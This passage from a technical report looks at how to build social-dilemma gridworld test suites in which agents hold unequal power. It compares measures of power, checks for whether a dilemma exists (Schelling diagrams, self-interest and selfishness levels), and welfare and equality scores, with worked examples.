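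Each theft also gives only a limited advantage. Demir and colleagues allow only one coin on the map at a time and set the regrowth rate to 0.1. If that is the chance per step that a new coin appears, a theft affects two or three coins at most. Lengthening the 25-step period would make the seats more unequal, and reducing it to zero would make them equal.

### One setting for the example game

The game from the start of the report has a strong player whose cooperation is worth 6 to the other player and a weak player whose cooperation is worth 2. Replacing these numbers with 4 + k and 4 − k turns the fixed example into an adjustable setting, constructed here for illustration. Cooperating still costs either player 1. The payoffs are:

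- Strong player: R = 3 − k, S = −1, T = 4 − k, P = 0
- Weak player: R = 3 + k, S = −1, T = 4 + k, P = 0

At k = 0 the players are equal, and k = 2 gives the original game. For every k, mutual cooperation produces a total of 6, and greed and fear both equal 1 for each player. Changing k changes only how much each player's choice matters to the other. There is an upper limit on k because the strong player must still gain something from mutual cooperation.

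| k | Strong player's loss if the weak one defects | Weak player's loss if the strong one defects | Chance of another round that keeps a selfish strong player cooperating | The same for a selfish weak player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The losses are measured from mutual cooperation. As k rises, the strong player has less to fear from retaliation. It also needs less regard for its partner to cooperate, since the required w falls from 1/4 to 1/6. An agent that cooperates in the strong seat at k = 0 but defects at k = 2 was probably responding to the threat of retaliation, because regard for its partner would have given it more reason to keep cooperating.

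One drawback is that k also changes how the players share the gains from cooperation. At k = 2 the weak player gets 5 and the strong player gets 1, so a strong player that dislikes unequal outcomes might defect for that reason. Adding k to all the strong player's payoffs and subtracting k from all the weak player's would remove this difference. By the rule that Tewolde describes, these constants leave the best choices of selfish players unchanged. At k = 2 the game becomes:

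| | Weak cooperates | Weak defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Strong defects** | 4, −3 | 2, −2 |

Mutual cooperation now gives each player 3 for any k, and each player's effect on the other is unchanged. This version looks more like an ordinary imbalance of power, because without cooperation the strong player does fairly well and the weak player does badly.

Coins can be given almost the same structure. The weak seat loses 2 + d when the strong seat takes one of its coins, and the strong seat loses 2 − d when the weak seat takes one of its coins. Every coin still earns 1 for the player who takes it. On the earlier estimate, both players get 10 from mutual cooperation and 15 from defecting against a cooperator, for any d. Under mutual defection, the strong seat gets 5d and the weak seat gets −5d. When its partner defects instead of cooperating, the strong seat's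 payoff falls by 15 − 5d and the weak seat's by 15 + 5d. Apart from scale, this is the adjusted example game with 3 ± d in place of 4 ± k.

The match is only approximate in actual play, because a player that loses 3 whenever its partner takes one of its coins has more reason to hurry to its own coins than a player that loses 1. Even so, a designer can adjust the difference in power by changing the penalties alone, whereas scaling the penalties and rewards together creates no difference.

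### Measuring how much power a seat has

Power can be read directly from the payoffs in the example game, but it has to be estimated in a gridworld, and the available measures don't all detect the same settings.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much harm one agent could do by changing a single action. Agent j's power over agent i in state s is

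power = (i's expected return if j acts as usual) − (i's expected return if j takes the action that is worst for i)

In both cases, j returns to its usual policy afterwards. Power in this sense is relative, so j has no power over i if all of j's actions reduce i's reward by the same amount.

Li and Dennis calculated the power that agents have over each other in a two-player version of Overcooked, a cooking game on a grid. One player can reach only onions, the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The players share a nearby pot, and each also has a private pot farther away. If one player uses the shared pot, the pair can make 9 soups per episode, but the other player can spoil a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make 8 soups and neither can interfere. When Li and Dennis trained agents to limit their exposure to interference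 as well as to cook, reward fell by about 10%, and the power that each agent had over the other fell by about 60%.

Li and Dennis computed exact values by simulating the rest of the episode after each of the other player's possible actions. This is feasible in Coins or Harvest, where agents have only a few actions, but it requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Because the process was slow, they did it only once every several hundred training iterations.

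This measure has two weaknesses for a suite of dilemmas. It covers a single step, so it can capture the effect of firing a beam but not of stripping an orchard, which takes many steps. It also depends on how the agents already behave. A strong player that always defects in the example game has no power by this measure, because it is already doing the weak player as much harm as it can.

De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, avoids the second problem by comparing the best and the worst that one player could do for another. The index is

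ρ_ij = (j's payoff if i tries to help j − j's payoff if i tries to harm j) / (j's payoff if everyone tries to help j − j's payoff if everyone tries to harm j)

The numerator assumes that every player except i is selfish. A value of 1 means that i completely controls j's payoff, and 0 means that i has no influence on it. In a two-player dilemma with greed and fear, where each player can only cooperate or defect, the index reduces to (T − P)/(T − S), where T, P and S are j's payoffs. The table applies this formula to the settings above.

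| Setting | Loss from the other's defection | De Luca's index |
|---|---|---|
| Example game, k = 0 | 4 for both | 0.80 over both |
| Example game, k = 2 | Weak 6, strong 2 | 0.86 over weak, 0.67 over strong |
| Coins, scaled rewards and penalties | High-reward 22.5, low-reward 7.5 | 0.75 over both |
| Coins, penalties of 3 and 1 | Weak 20, strong 10 | 0.80 over weak, 0.67 over strong |
| Coins, 15 red and 5 blue | Red 22.5, blue 7.5 | 0.90 over red, 0.50 over blue |

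The index is correctly equal for both players when the designer has only scaled the rewards, but it makes other differences in power look small. At k = 2, a defection by the strong player lowers its partner's payoff by three times as much as one by the weak player, yet their indices are 0.86 and 0.67 respectively. This is because the index measures each player's influence relative to its partner's range of payoffs, and the strong player's range is much smaller. A suite could report both the index and the payoff loss.

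In a gridworld, a researcher could estimate the index by changing the agents' rewards during training. For example, the strong seat could be rewarded for raising its partner's return to measure how much it can help, and for lowering that return to measure how much it can harm. With two agents this takes six training runs, three for each direction of influence, because when a selfish agent has a helpful partner, both are already trained to raise the selfish agent's return. For Coins, the six runs would take less than 18 hours at SocialJax's reported speed. The result would be an estimate because trained agents might not find the most helpful or harmful policies. Using only cooperative and defecting policies would require less computation, because the four payoffs for each seat are already needed to check that the game is a dilemma.

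Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, take a different approach and treat power as the ability to attain many possible goals. They define a person's power in state s as

W(s) = log₂ Σ_g V(s, g)^ζ

where V(s, g) is the probability that the person reaches goal g when trying to, given what they know, how well they choose and how others behave. A person who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so each doubling of the options adds one bit. Setting ζ above 1 gives more weight to reliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes counts as 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, counts as 0.

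Heitzig and Potham tested this measure in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a simulated human from part of the map. Every open square counted as a possible goal. A robot rewarded for increasing the human's power learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way in all five training runs. The robot could store its estimates in tables because the map was so small. Larger maps would require neural networks, and Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether learning with them would always converge.

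W measures what an agent can achieve, not its power over another agent. One could measure that power by calculating the weak seat's W twice, once with a helpful partner and once with an obstructive one. If the weak seat can normally reach 64 squares, but the strong seat can confine it to 8 by guarding an entrance, the strong seat controls 3 of the weak seat's 6 bits. This method would suit settings that affect exclusion, access or information. It would miss k and the coin penalties, which change what outcomes are worth but not which squares an agent can reach.

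A related measure, empowerment, is the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. It is difficult to compute exactly, so *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) approximates it by how widely an agent's final positions vary when the agent moves at random. On an open grid, empowerment is highest in the centre and lowest in the corners, so a fair comparison of two seats would have to average over many positions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that such estimates are practical with several agents. It estimates the empowerment of an assistant, a user and a bystander from sampled continuations of the game in its test suite, Disempower-Grid.

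Other published measures are less suitable. Hu and colleagues measure the distance between two agents by comparing, for instance, how each affects the world in situations that arise during training. In a test with two pairs of agents, the method correctly separated the pairs for each kind of difference. But the distance doesn't indicate which agent has the advantage. Pant and Yu's values do indicate which side depends more on the other. Their model of the partnership between Sony and Samsung sets Sony's dependence on Samsung at 0.86 and Samsung's dependence on Sony at 0.64. Researchers derived those values from historical records, but an invented gridworld has no such records.

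De Luca's index, together with the raw losses, would probably be the best general choice, because it needs few extra runs and detects differences in payoffs. A suite that varies views, barriers or time-outs should also include a goal-based measure. All measures should use the same reference policies at every setting. Otherwise a seat could appear to gain power just because a more aggressive agent was occupying it.

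## Checking that an altered environment is still a social dilemma

Making the seats less equal in power can remove the dilemma for one of them. In the example game, where k sets the difference in power, the strong player gets 3 − k from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. At k = 3 the two outcomes are worth the same to it, and above that it prefers mutual defection. Something similar happens in Harvest if a single strong seat has every patch to itself. Leaving apples to regrow is then in that player's own long-term interest, so it isn't evidence of regard for others.

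A setting can also keep the dilemma but make it harder. Suppose an agent gives its partner's payoff a weight w of 0.3. In the weak seat of the example game, cooperating is worthwhile if w is above 1/(4 − k), which is 0.25 at k = 0 and 0.33 at k = 1. The agent would cooperate at the first setting and defect at the second, although its regard for its partner has not changed. Designers of a suite therefore have to check, at every setting, whether each seat still faces a dilemma and how strong the dilemma is.

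### Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram, which the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973, plots the payoffs for cooperating and defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. If the line for defecting is higher on the left, where few others cooperate, the incentive to defect is called fear. If it is higher on the right, where most others cooperate, the incentive is called greed. In a social dilemma, mutual cooperation must have a higher payoff than mutual defection, so the right end of the line for cooperating must be higher than the left end of the line for defecting.

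In a gridworld, the cooperators and defectors have to be trained policies. *SocialJax* uses this procedure:

1. Train one group of agents on a common reward, the total for the whole group. These are the cooperators.
2. Train another group in which each agent receives only its own reward. These are the defectors.
3. Put the two kinds together in different proportions and average the rewards of each kind over 30 episodes.
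4. Plot the two averages against the number of cooperating co-players.

The diagrams for Clean Up, Coop Mining and Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena mainly show greed. In Clean Up, for instance, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough do, another agent earns more by eating than by cleaning. The diagrams for the other six environments show fear. On the Open map of Commons Harvest, a single defector is enough to ruin the others' returns by taking the last apple in each patch. On the Closed map it takes more than one, since a defector that has stripped one room still has to find its way into the other.

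These results depend on the policies as well as the game. By the earlier estimate for Coins, a player gains by taking a cooperator's coins, but SocialJax found that an agent facing a cooperator does better by cooperating too, possibly because the defectors had trained only with other defectors and never learned to exploit a cooperator. The evidence on Commons Harvest also conflicts. In their 2025 work on Markov games, Willis and colleagues found that defecting always gave an agent an advantage, however many others cooperated, but on SocialJax's Open map it gave no advantage if everyone else cooperated. The two versions have different layouts, and the cooperators had different training.

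A more direct test of greed would be to fill all the other seats with fixed cooperators and train a new selfish agent against them. If the new agent learns to earn more than a cooperator would in the same seat, the temptation is real. If it doesn't, either the seat has no temptation or the training failed to find it.

### A separate diagram for each seat

Averaging over agents works only if they are interchangeable. Willis and colleagues justify it for their environments on the grounds that all agents have the same abilities and start in random places. With unequal seats, the average can show a dilemma that one seat doesn't face. These are the payoffs in the example game at k = 4:

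| Seat | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 7 | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The strong player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so this is not a social dilemma. But the average row is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is the same for every value of k. A designer who looked only at the averaged diagram would see no difference between equal seats and a setting where the game is no longer a social dilemma.

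Averages can also hide which player has an incentive to defect. If the player in the strong seat gains 3 by defecting and the player in the weak seat loses 1, the averaged diagram shows a gain of 1, as though both had an incentive to defect.

Demir and colleagues avoid this by drawing separate lines for each agent in several unequal versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier research. In larger groups, it also matters which of the others cooperate. For their Harvest variants, with five agents of each type, an ordinary diagram needs 11 mixes of cooperators and defectors, from none cooperating to all ten, but counting the cooperators of each type separately gives 36. The extra games should take little compute compared with training the agents.

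Designers who use separate diagrams must also choose the cooperators more carefully. When Willis and colleagues trained agents in Clean Up to share their rewards, one agent became a full-time cleaner that ate no apples and received only its share of what the others earned. Without the sharing, that policy would earn nothing, so an agent playing it would have no reason to prefer mutual cooperation. In a symmetric game, the designer can assume that any agent might have been the cleaner and average over the roles. But if the weak seat always does the cleaning, the check fails for that seat. The designer would then need to find cooperative policies that divide the work differently, or accept that the weak seat gains nothing from cooperation in that setting.

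### The self-interest level

A Schelling diagram shows whether there is a dilemma but doesn't reduce its strength to a number. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) measure strength by how much of their rewards players would have to share before cooperation became the better choice for all of them. Suppose each of n players keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Player i then receives

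r′_i = s r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other players' rewards)

The symmetrical self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which every player does better by cooperating, whatever the others do. When s* is high, a little sharing is enough to make cooperation the better choice. s* can't be below 1/n, because at s = 1/n everyone receives an equal share of the total, and cooperating always raises the total in a dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it.

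In the example game at k = 2, the strong player loses 1 by cooperating and the weak player gains 6. The strong player bears a share s of the loss and receives a share 1 − s of the gain, so it cooperates if s < 6(1 − s), or s < 6/7. The weak player also loses 1 by cooperating, but the strong player gains only 2, so the weak player cooperates if s < 2(1 − s), or s < 2/3. Both conditions must hold, so the level is 2/3. For other values of k, the limit on s is (4 + k)/(5 + k) for the strong player and (4 − k)/(5 − k) for the weak player.

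| k | Strong player's limit | Weak player's limit | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 (dilemma ends) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The level falls as k rises, so the game as a whole gets harder. This is entirely because the weak player needs more and more of its partner's reward to make cooperating worthwhile. The dilemma actually gets slightly easier for the strong player. A test of alignment is most informative in the strong seat, so a suite should report the limit for each seat as well as the overall level.

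The same pattern holds in Coins when the penalty is 2 + d for the weak seat and 2 − d for the strong one. The earlier estimate gives a level of (3 − d)/(4 − d), which is 0.75 when the penalties are equal and falls to 0.5 at d = 2, where the strong seat no longer loses anything and the dilemma ends.

The general self-interest level, g*, lets each player give different shares of their reward to different players. A table of transfers specifies what fraction of each player's reward goes to whom. Each table that makes cooperation the best choice for everyone has a smallest share that any player keeps of their own reward, and g* is the largest of these smallest shares. For one-shot games, Willis and colleagues find g* with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, though the time needed roughly triples with each extra player.

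Choosing the recipients lets players keep more of their own reward when each player affects only some of the others. In one three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's cooperation gives 3 to a single neighbour. The symmetrical level is 3/5, but players who share only with the neighbour who can help them can keep 3/4, which is the general level. If the 3 is split between the other two players, both levels are 3/5. In an irregular three-player game that Willis and colleagues made up as a test, the general level was 0.487 and the symmetrical level was 0.364.

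The example game has only two players, so there is nobody else to choose and the general level is also 2/3. The weak player would have to give up only 1/9 of its reward to secure the strong player's cooperation. It can't keep the remaining 2/9, because it would then have a reason to defect again. Willis and colleagues call this 2/9 excess reward and leave open how to divide it fairly.

In one of their games, a "tycoon" has power over all the other players. The tycoon plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of them, and they play only with the tycoon. With the payoffs of the standard example (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), both levels are 3/5 with three players and 1/3 with seven. The tycoon sets the limit because it has to give every other player a reason to cooperate.

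Both levels assume that a unit of reward is worth the same to everyone. This is a problem when a setting changes the scale of one agent's rewards. When Willis and colleagues tripled one player's payoffs in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the level fell from 3/4 to 1/2, although neither player's selfish choices had changed. They also had to subtract a tiny amount from that player's payoff for defecting alone, because otherwise its defection would have left the players' combined payoff unchanged.

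The version of Coins with a high-reward and a low-reward agent has the same three-to-one ratio. On the earlier estimate, the high-reward agent gains 7.5 by defecting and its partner loses 7.5. The game meets the conditions that Demir and colleagues apply to each agent, but it fails the requirement that cooperating always raises the total. A score based on total return would therefore not change when the high-reward agent defects.

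### Estimating the level by training

A gridworld has far too many possible policies to calculate the level exactly. The 2025 method of Willis and colleagues estimates it by training agents to be selfish and then making them share more and more until they cooperate:

1. Train one agent alone, then add players one at a time until the group is complete. Each agent keeps all of its own reward.
2. Continue training the same agents while raising the amount they share in nine steps. At the first step, each agent keeps 20 times as much of its own reward as any co-player receives from it. At the last, it keeps the same amount as each co-player receives.
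3. Repeat everything with five random seeds, meaning five separate runs with different random starting points.
4. Find the value of s with the highest average total reward. Then use Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single control, to see which other values did significantly worse.
5. Take the largest s that did not do significantly worse as the estimate.

Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding, because the group has to unlearn its selfish habits. When the researchers started with agents that had trained alone and had no selfish habits towards others, groups also learned to cooperate at slightly higher values of s, though more slowly.

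Willis and colleagues applied the method to three Melting Pot games. The table gives the average total reward in two of them, each with seven agents, around the point where cooperation appeared. A result counts as significantly worse than the best one if its p-value is below 0.1.

| Share kept, s | Commons Harvest | p | Clean Up | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 0.01 | 3,646 | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 540 | best | 4,173 | 0.06 |
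| 0.25 | 510 | 0.17 | 4,613 | best |
| 0.22 | 524 | 0.27 | 4,289 | 0.20 |

The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The change in Commons Harvest is abrupt, but the result for Clean Up depends on the significance threshold. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the reward at s = 0.29 would no longer count as significantly worse, and the two games would have the same estimate.

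The method also treats the lack of a significant difference as a sign of full cooperation. With fewer seeds or noisier training, differences are harder to detect, so the estimated level tends to rise. A suite that compared settings would need the same number of seeds for each and should check that their results vary by similar amounts. Otherwise a setting could look easier just because its training was less stable.

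The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma. Sharing didn't raise the total, and the Schelling diagram showed that the group did best with one defector. Eating a green mushroom rewards everybody, and it also benefits the eater later, because each mushroom eaten makes more of its own colour grow and the others eat the new ones. It is therefore not the sacrifice it appears to be. Agents discovered this only if they had started in small groups, where each agent's share of a green mushroom is larger. Neither the designers' intention nor the behavior of agents that haven't learned a game well is enough to establish that the game is a dilemma.

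Whether an environment is a social dilemma can depend as much on the number of players as on the rules. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. A designer who adds weak players to increase inequality may therefore also create the dilemma.

When seats are unequal, using a single value of s for all of them shows only the level at which the most reluctant seat cooperates. Willis and colleagues suggest using separate values for different types of agent, but leave this to future work. It would take much more computation, because trying nine values for each of two types means 81 combinations instead of nine, and their existing procedure already takes about 1.4 billion steps for a seven-player game.

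A cheaper approximation, constructed here, uses the payoffs from the separate Schelling diagrams. If defecting gains a seat G and costs the other n − 1 players L in total, the seat prefers to cooperate when

s < L / (L + (n − 1)G)

The designer would calculate this for every combination of the others' choices in which defecting gives a higher reward than cooperating, and take the lowest result. In the example game, this gives the same 6/7 and 2/3 as before. The approximation covers only the policies used in the diagrams, so running the full training method at a few settings would be a sensible check.

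### Partial sharing in SocialJax

SocialJax reports how agents performed at five levels of reward sharing in each of its nine environments. The level is a ratio of what an agent gains from a co-player's reward to what it gains from an equal reward of its own. The ratio is 0 when agents keep all their own rewards and 1 when they share all rewards equally. The last column takes the smallest ratio at which agents achieved at least 95% of the best return and converts it to the share of its own reward that each agent keeps.

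| Environment | Players | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.67 |
| Harvest: Open | 7 | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 0.14 |
| Harvest: Closed | 7 | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.18 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 7 | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.18 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.25 |
| Coop Mining | 6 | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.44 |
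| Mushrooms | 5 | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.33 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 0.20 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 4 or 5 | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.33–0.40 |

(The description of the Arena game gives four players, but a table of its characteristics gives five.)

These are rough estimates of the self-interest level, because the steps between ratios are large. SocialJax leaves formal estimates to later work. For Coins, the results agree with the calculation, since a level of 0.75 corresponds to a ratio of 1/3, and returns rise sharply between ratios of 0.25 and 0.5. The share for Clean Up also matches the estimate from Melting Pot. The result for Harvest: Open doesn't match. Agents there needed a fully common reward to cooperate, while agents in the Melting Pot version cooperated when each kept 0.29 of its own reward.

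In Clean Up, a ratio of 0.5 produced a return of 1,780, nearly twice the 970 from a common reward. A common reward gives agents no reason to defect, but it makes learning harder because an agent can't easily tell which of its actions raised the group's total, and it receives reward even if it does nothing. The standard deviation at 0.5 was 340, but the gap is still large.

This affects the dilemma check because SocialJax takes its cooperators from agents trained on a common reward. In Clean Up, these agents are far from the best cooperators. It would be better to use agents trained at whichever ratio gives the highest return, as long as they also pass the check for each seat. These agents could also provide an upper reference point for normalising scores.

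### The selfishness level and the price of anarchy

Two older measures also describe the conflict between individual and collective interest. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds α times the total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium. It equals the largest ratio of what a player would gain by leaving that outcome to what the group would lose.

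In the example game at k = 2, the strong player gains 1 by defecting and the total falls by 5, a ratio of 1/5. The weak player also gains 1, but the total falls by only 1, so the selfishness level is 1. For any k below 3, the selfishness level is 1/(3 − k), which grows without limit as k approaches 3, where the dilemma ends.

The price of anarchy is the highest possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. It measures how much the group loses through selfishness. The table compares the measures for the three standard games of Leibo and colleagues and for the example game, counting only equilibria in which nobody chooses at random.

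| Game | Self-interest level | Selfishness level | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Chicken | 0.67 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.67 | 0 | 4 |
| Example game, k = 0 | 0.80 | 0.33 | undefined |
| Example game, k = 2 | 0.67 | 1 | undefined |

The first two measures give different results for Stag Hunt. The selfishness level is 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. The self-interest level also accounts for a player who expects the other to defect, and who will therefore defect too unless the players share some of their rewards. It is the safer choice for a suite that tests agents with unfamiliar partners, since those agents can't count on everyone cooperating.

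*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) gives the selfishness level of a two-player dilemma as (T − R)/(2R − T) when there is greed and 0 when there isn't. This formula is correct when S = 0; otherwise the denominator should be 2R − T − S. The paper extends the measure to two-player sequential dilemmas by calculating it in every state where the players face a dilemma and taking the highest value, so a single state where exploitation is easy can determine the result for the whole game.

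Roesch and colleagues couldn't compute this value for Clean Up and Harvest, so they set α by hand. The total return improved noticeably at α = 100. At that setting, an agent values others' rewards 99% as much as its own, so the experiment shows the benefit of a nearly common reward but doesn't test whether the selfishness level predicts when cooperation begins.

In some games, no finite α is enough. Apt and Schäfer prove this for a version of the tragedy of the commons in which players choose how much of a resource to use. Near the best total, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's total but still benefits the player, so the ratio of the player's gain to the group's loss has no upper limit. The estimates for Commons Harvest are finite partly because the method accepts any total that is close enough to the best.

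The price of anarchy is a poor way to compare settings. In the example game, both players get 0 in the only equilibrium, so calculating it would require dividing 6 by 0. Adding 1 to every payoff would make the price of anarchy 4, and adding 10 would make it 1.3, though neither would change the players' incentives. The selfish agents in SocialJax's Clean Up also had a total return of 0, so the problem isn't confined to invented games.

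## Measures of global welfare and fairness

Once a designer has confirmed that every seat faces a dilemma, they need a way to score the outcomes that agents reach. A single agent can be judged by its return, but Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argue that no single number is enough to judge a group with mixed incentives. They trained agents in an early version of Commons Harvest and described each group by its efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Welfare economics offers several other scores. When power is unequal, these scores often lead to different conclusions about how the strong player ought to behave.

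In the formulas below, x_i is the return of agent i, averaged over episodes, and n is the number of agents.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function combines all the agents' returns into one score. The simplest is the sum of returns, or utilitarian welfare:

sum = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Perolat and colleagues divide the sum of the agents' returns by the length of the episode, and Demir and colleagues divide it by the number of agents. Neither division makes a difference when comparing outcomes of the same game. The sum doesn't depend on how returns are distributed, so returns of 6 and 0 score the same as 3 and 3.

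Another option is the return of the worst-off agent:

minimum = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety scenarios for language models, calls the lowest return among the agents Rawlsian welfare, after the philosopher John Rawls. Higher returns don't affect this measure, so returns of 1 and 1 score the same as 1 and 100. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by considering only Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no agent can gain without another losing.

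Nash welfare multiplies the agents' gains over a baseline d_i:

Nash welfare = (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

Cobben and colleagues use each player's lowest payoff in the game as the baseline, while Stastny and colleagues use what each player gets if the two fail to agree. The product of the agents' gains over their baselines is higher when the total is larger or more evenly split. But it is 0 whenever one agent gets exactly its baseline, whatever the others get, and it can be positive when two agents fall below their baselines.

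α-fairness comes from computer networking, where engineers use it to divide bandwidth between users. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to agents' expected returns:

α-fair welfare = u(ν + x₁) + … + u(ν + xₙ), where u(y) = y^(1−α) / (1 − α), or ln y if α = 1

The higher α is, the less an extra unit of reward counts for an agent that already has a lot. As α approaches 0, the score approaches the sum, and as α grows without limit, only the worst-off agent matters. At α = 1, the score is the logarithm of Nash welfare, as *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) points out. The constant ν keeps the quantities positive, which the formula requires.

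*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also includes the option of the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts the agents from worst-off to best-off and takes a weighted sum of their returns, with the largest weight on the worst-off.

### How the measures disagree

In the example game, suppose the weak player always cooperates and the strong player cooperates with probability p. The strong player's expected payoff is then 2 − p, and the weak player's is 6p − 1. The table compares the outcomes for three values of p with the outcome of mutual defection. Equality is the Gini-based score defined in the next subsection.

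| | Both defect | p = 0 | p = 3/7 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player's payoff | 0 | 2 | 1.57 | 1 |
| Weak player's payoff | 0 | −1 | 1.57 | 5 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 3.14 | 6 |
| Worst-off player | 0 | −1 | 1.57 | 1 |
| Nash welfare, from lowest payoffs | 1 | 0 | 6.61 | 12 |
| Equality | undefined | −0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

If the weak player always cooperates and the strong player cooperates in a fraction p of rounds, the sum of their payoffs is 1 + 5p and Nash welfare is (3 − p) × 6p. Both are highest when the strong player always cooperates. The payoff of the worst-off player is highest at p = 3/7, where both players get 11/7. By this measure, the strong player ought to defect in four rounds out of seven. The measure favours the strong player because, despite having more power, it is the poorer of the two under full cooperation.

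With α-fairness, the best p depends on α. If ν is 0, full cooperation is best for any α up to about 1.1. At α = 2 the best p is 0.70, and it approaches 3/7 as α rises further. The choice of ν also affects the result, although its purpose is purely technical. Setting ν to 1 raises the best p at α = 2 to 0.87, and setting it to 10 makes full cooperation best for any α up to about 5.8. With the generalised Gini function and weights that add up to 1, the best p drops abruptly from 1 to 3/7 when the worst-off player's weight rises above 6/7.

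Averaging before or after taking the minimum can also reverse a result. In each round, the worse-off player gets 1 if the strong player cooperates and −1 if it defects. The average of these minimums is 2p − 1, which is highest at p = 1, while the minimum of the two average payoffs is highest at p = 3/7. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for averaging first, on the grounds that maximising the average of a non-linear score doesn't guarantee fair treatment. That makes sense when the same two parties meet many times, because later rounds can make up for a bad one. It is less convincing when each episode represents a separate encounter between strangers.

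These disagreements between measures partly reflect the baseline of each player's payoffs. The adjusted version of the example game adds 2 to all the strong player's payoffs and subtracts 2 from all the weak player's, so mutual cooperation gives each of them 3. The sum, the minimum, Nash welfare and equality are then all highest at full cooperation (p = 1). This is a change for the minimum, even though the adjustment leaves both players' power and incentives the same.

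### Equality and the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of income inequality. Perolat and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a score for equality:

equality = 1 − (sum of |x_i − x_j| over all i and j) / (2n × sum of returns)

With two players, equality measured as one minus the Gini coefficient is 1 − |x₁ − x₂| / (2(x₁ + x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are the players' returns. It does not depend on the size of the total, so multiplying both returns by ten leaves it unchanged.

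*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes a score of 0 as one agent receiving all the rewards. By the formula above, that case scores 1/n, which is close to 0 in a large group but 0.5 with two players. Replacing n with n − 1 in the denominator, as in Corrado Gini's original definition, lowers the score to 0. Full cooperation in the example game scores 0.67 with n and 0.33 with n − 1, so a suite has to state which version it uses.

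A more serious fault is that the equality measure gives a perfect score when everyone is equally badly off. When both players in the example defect, each gets 0 and the formula divides 0 by 0. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids the division by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator of the Gini coefficient. Mutual defection then scores 1, higher than the 0.67 for mutual cooperation. The selfish agents in SocialJax's Clean Up, which had a total return of 0, would also get a perfect score.

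Philosophers call this the levelling down objection. In *Equality or priority*, Parfit (1991) directs it at the view that inequality is bad in itself, which implies that a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than a world where some people are better off. Most people find this hard to accept. Parfit contrasts this view with the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Larry Temkin replies that an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anybody. A suite doesn't have to settle that dispute, but it should not reward equality on its own. α-fairness is closer to the priority view, because it gives extra weight to gains to the worst off and never rises just because somebody has lost.

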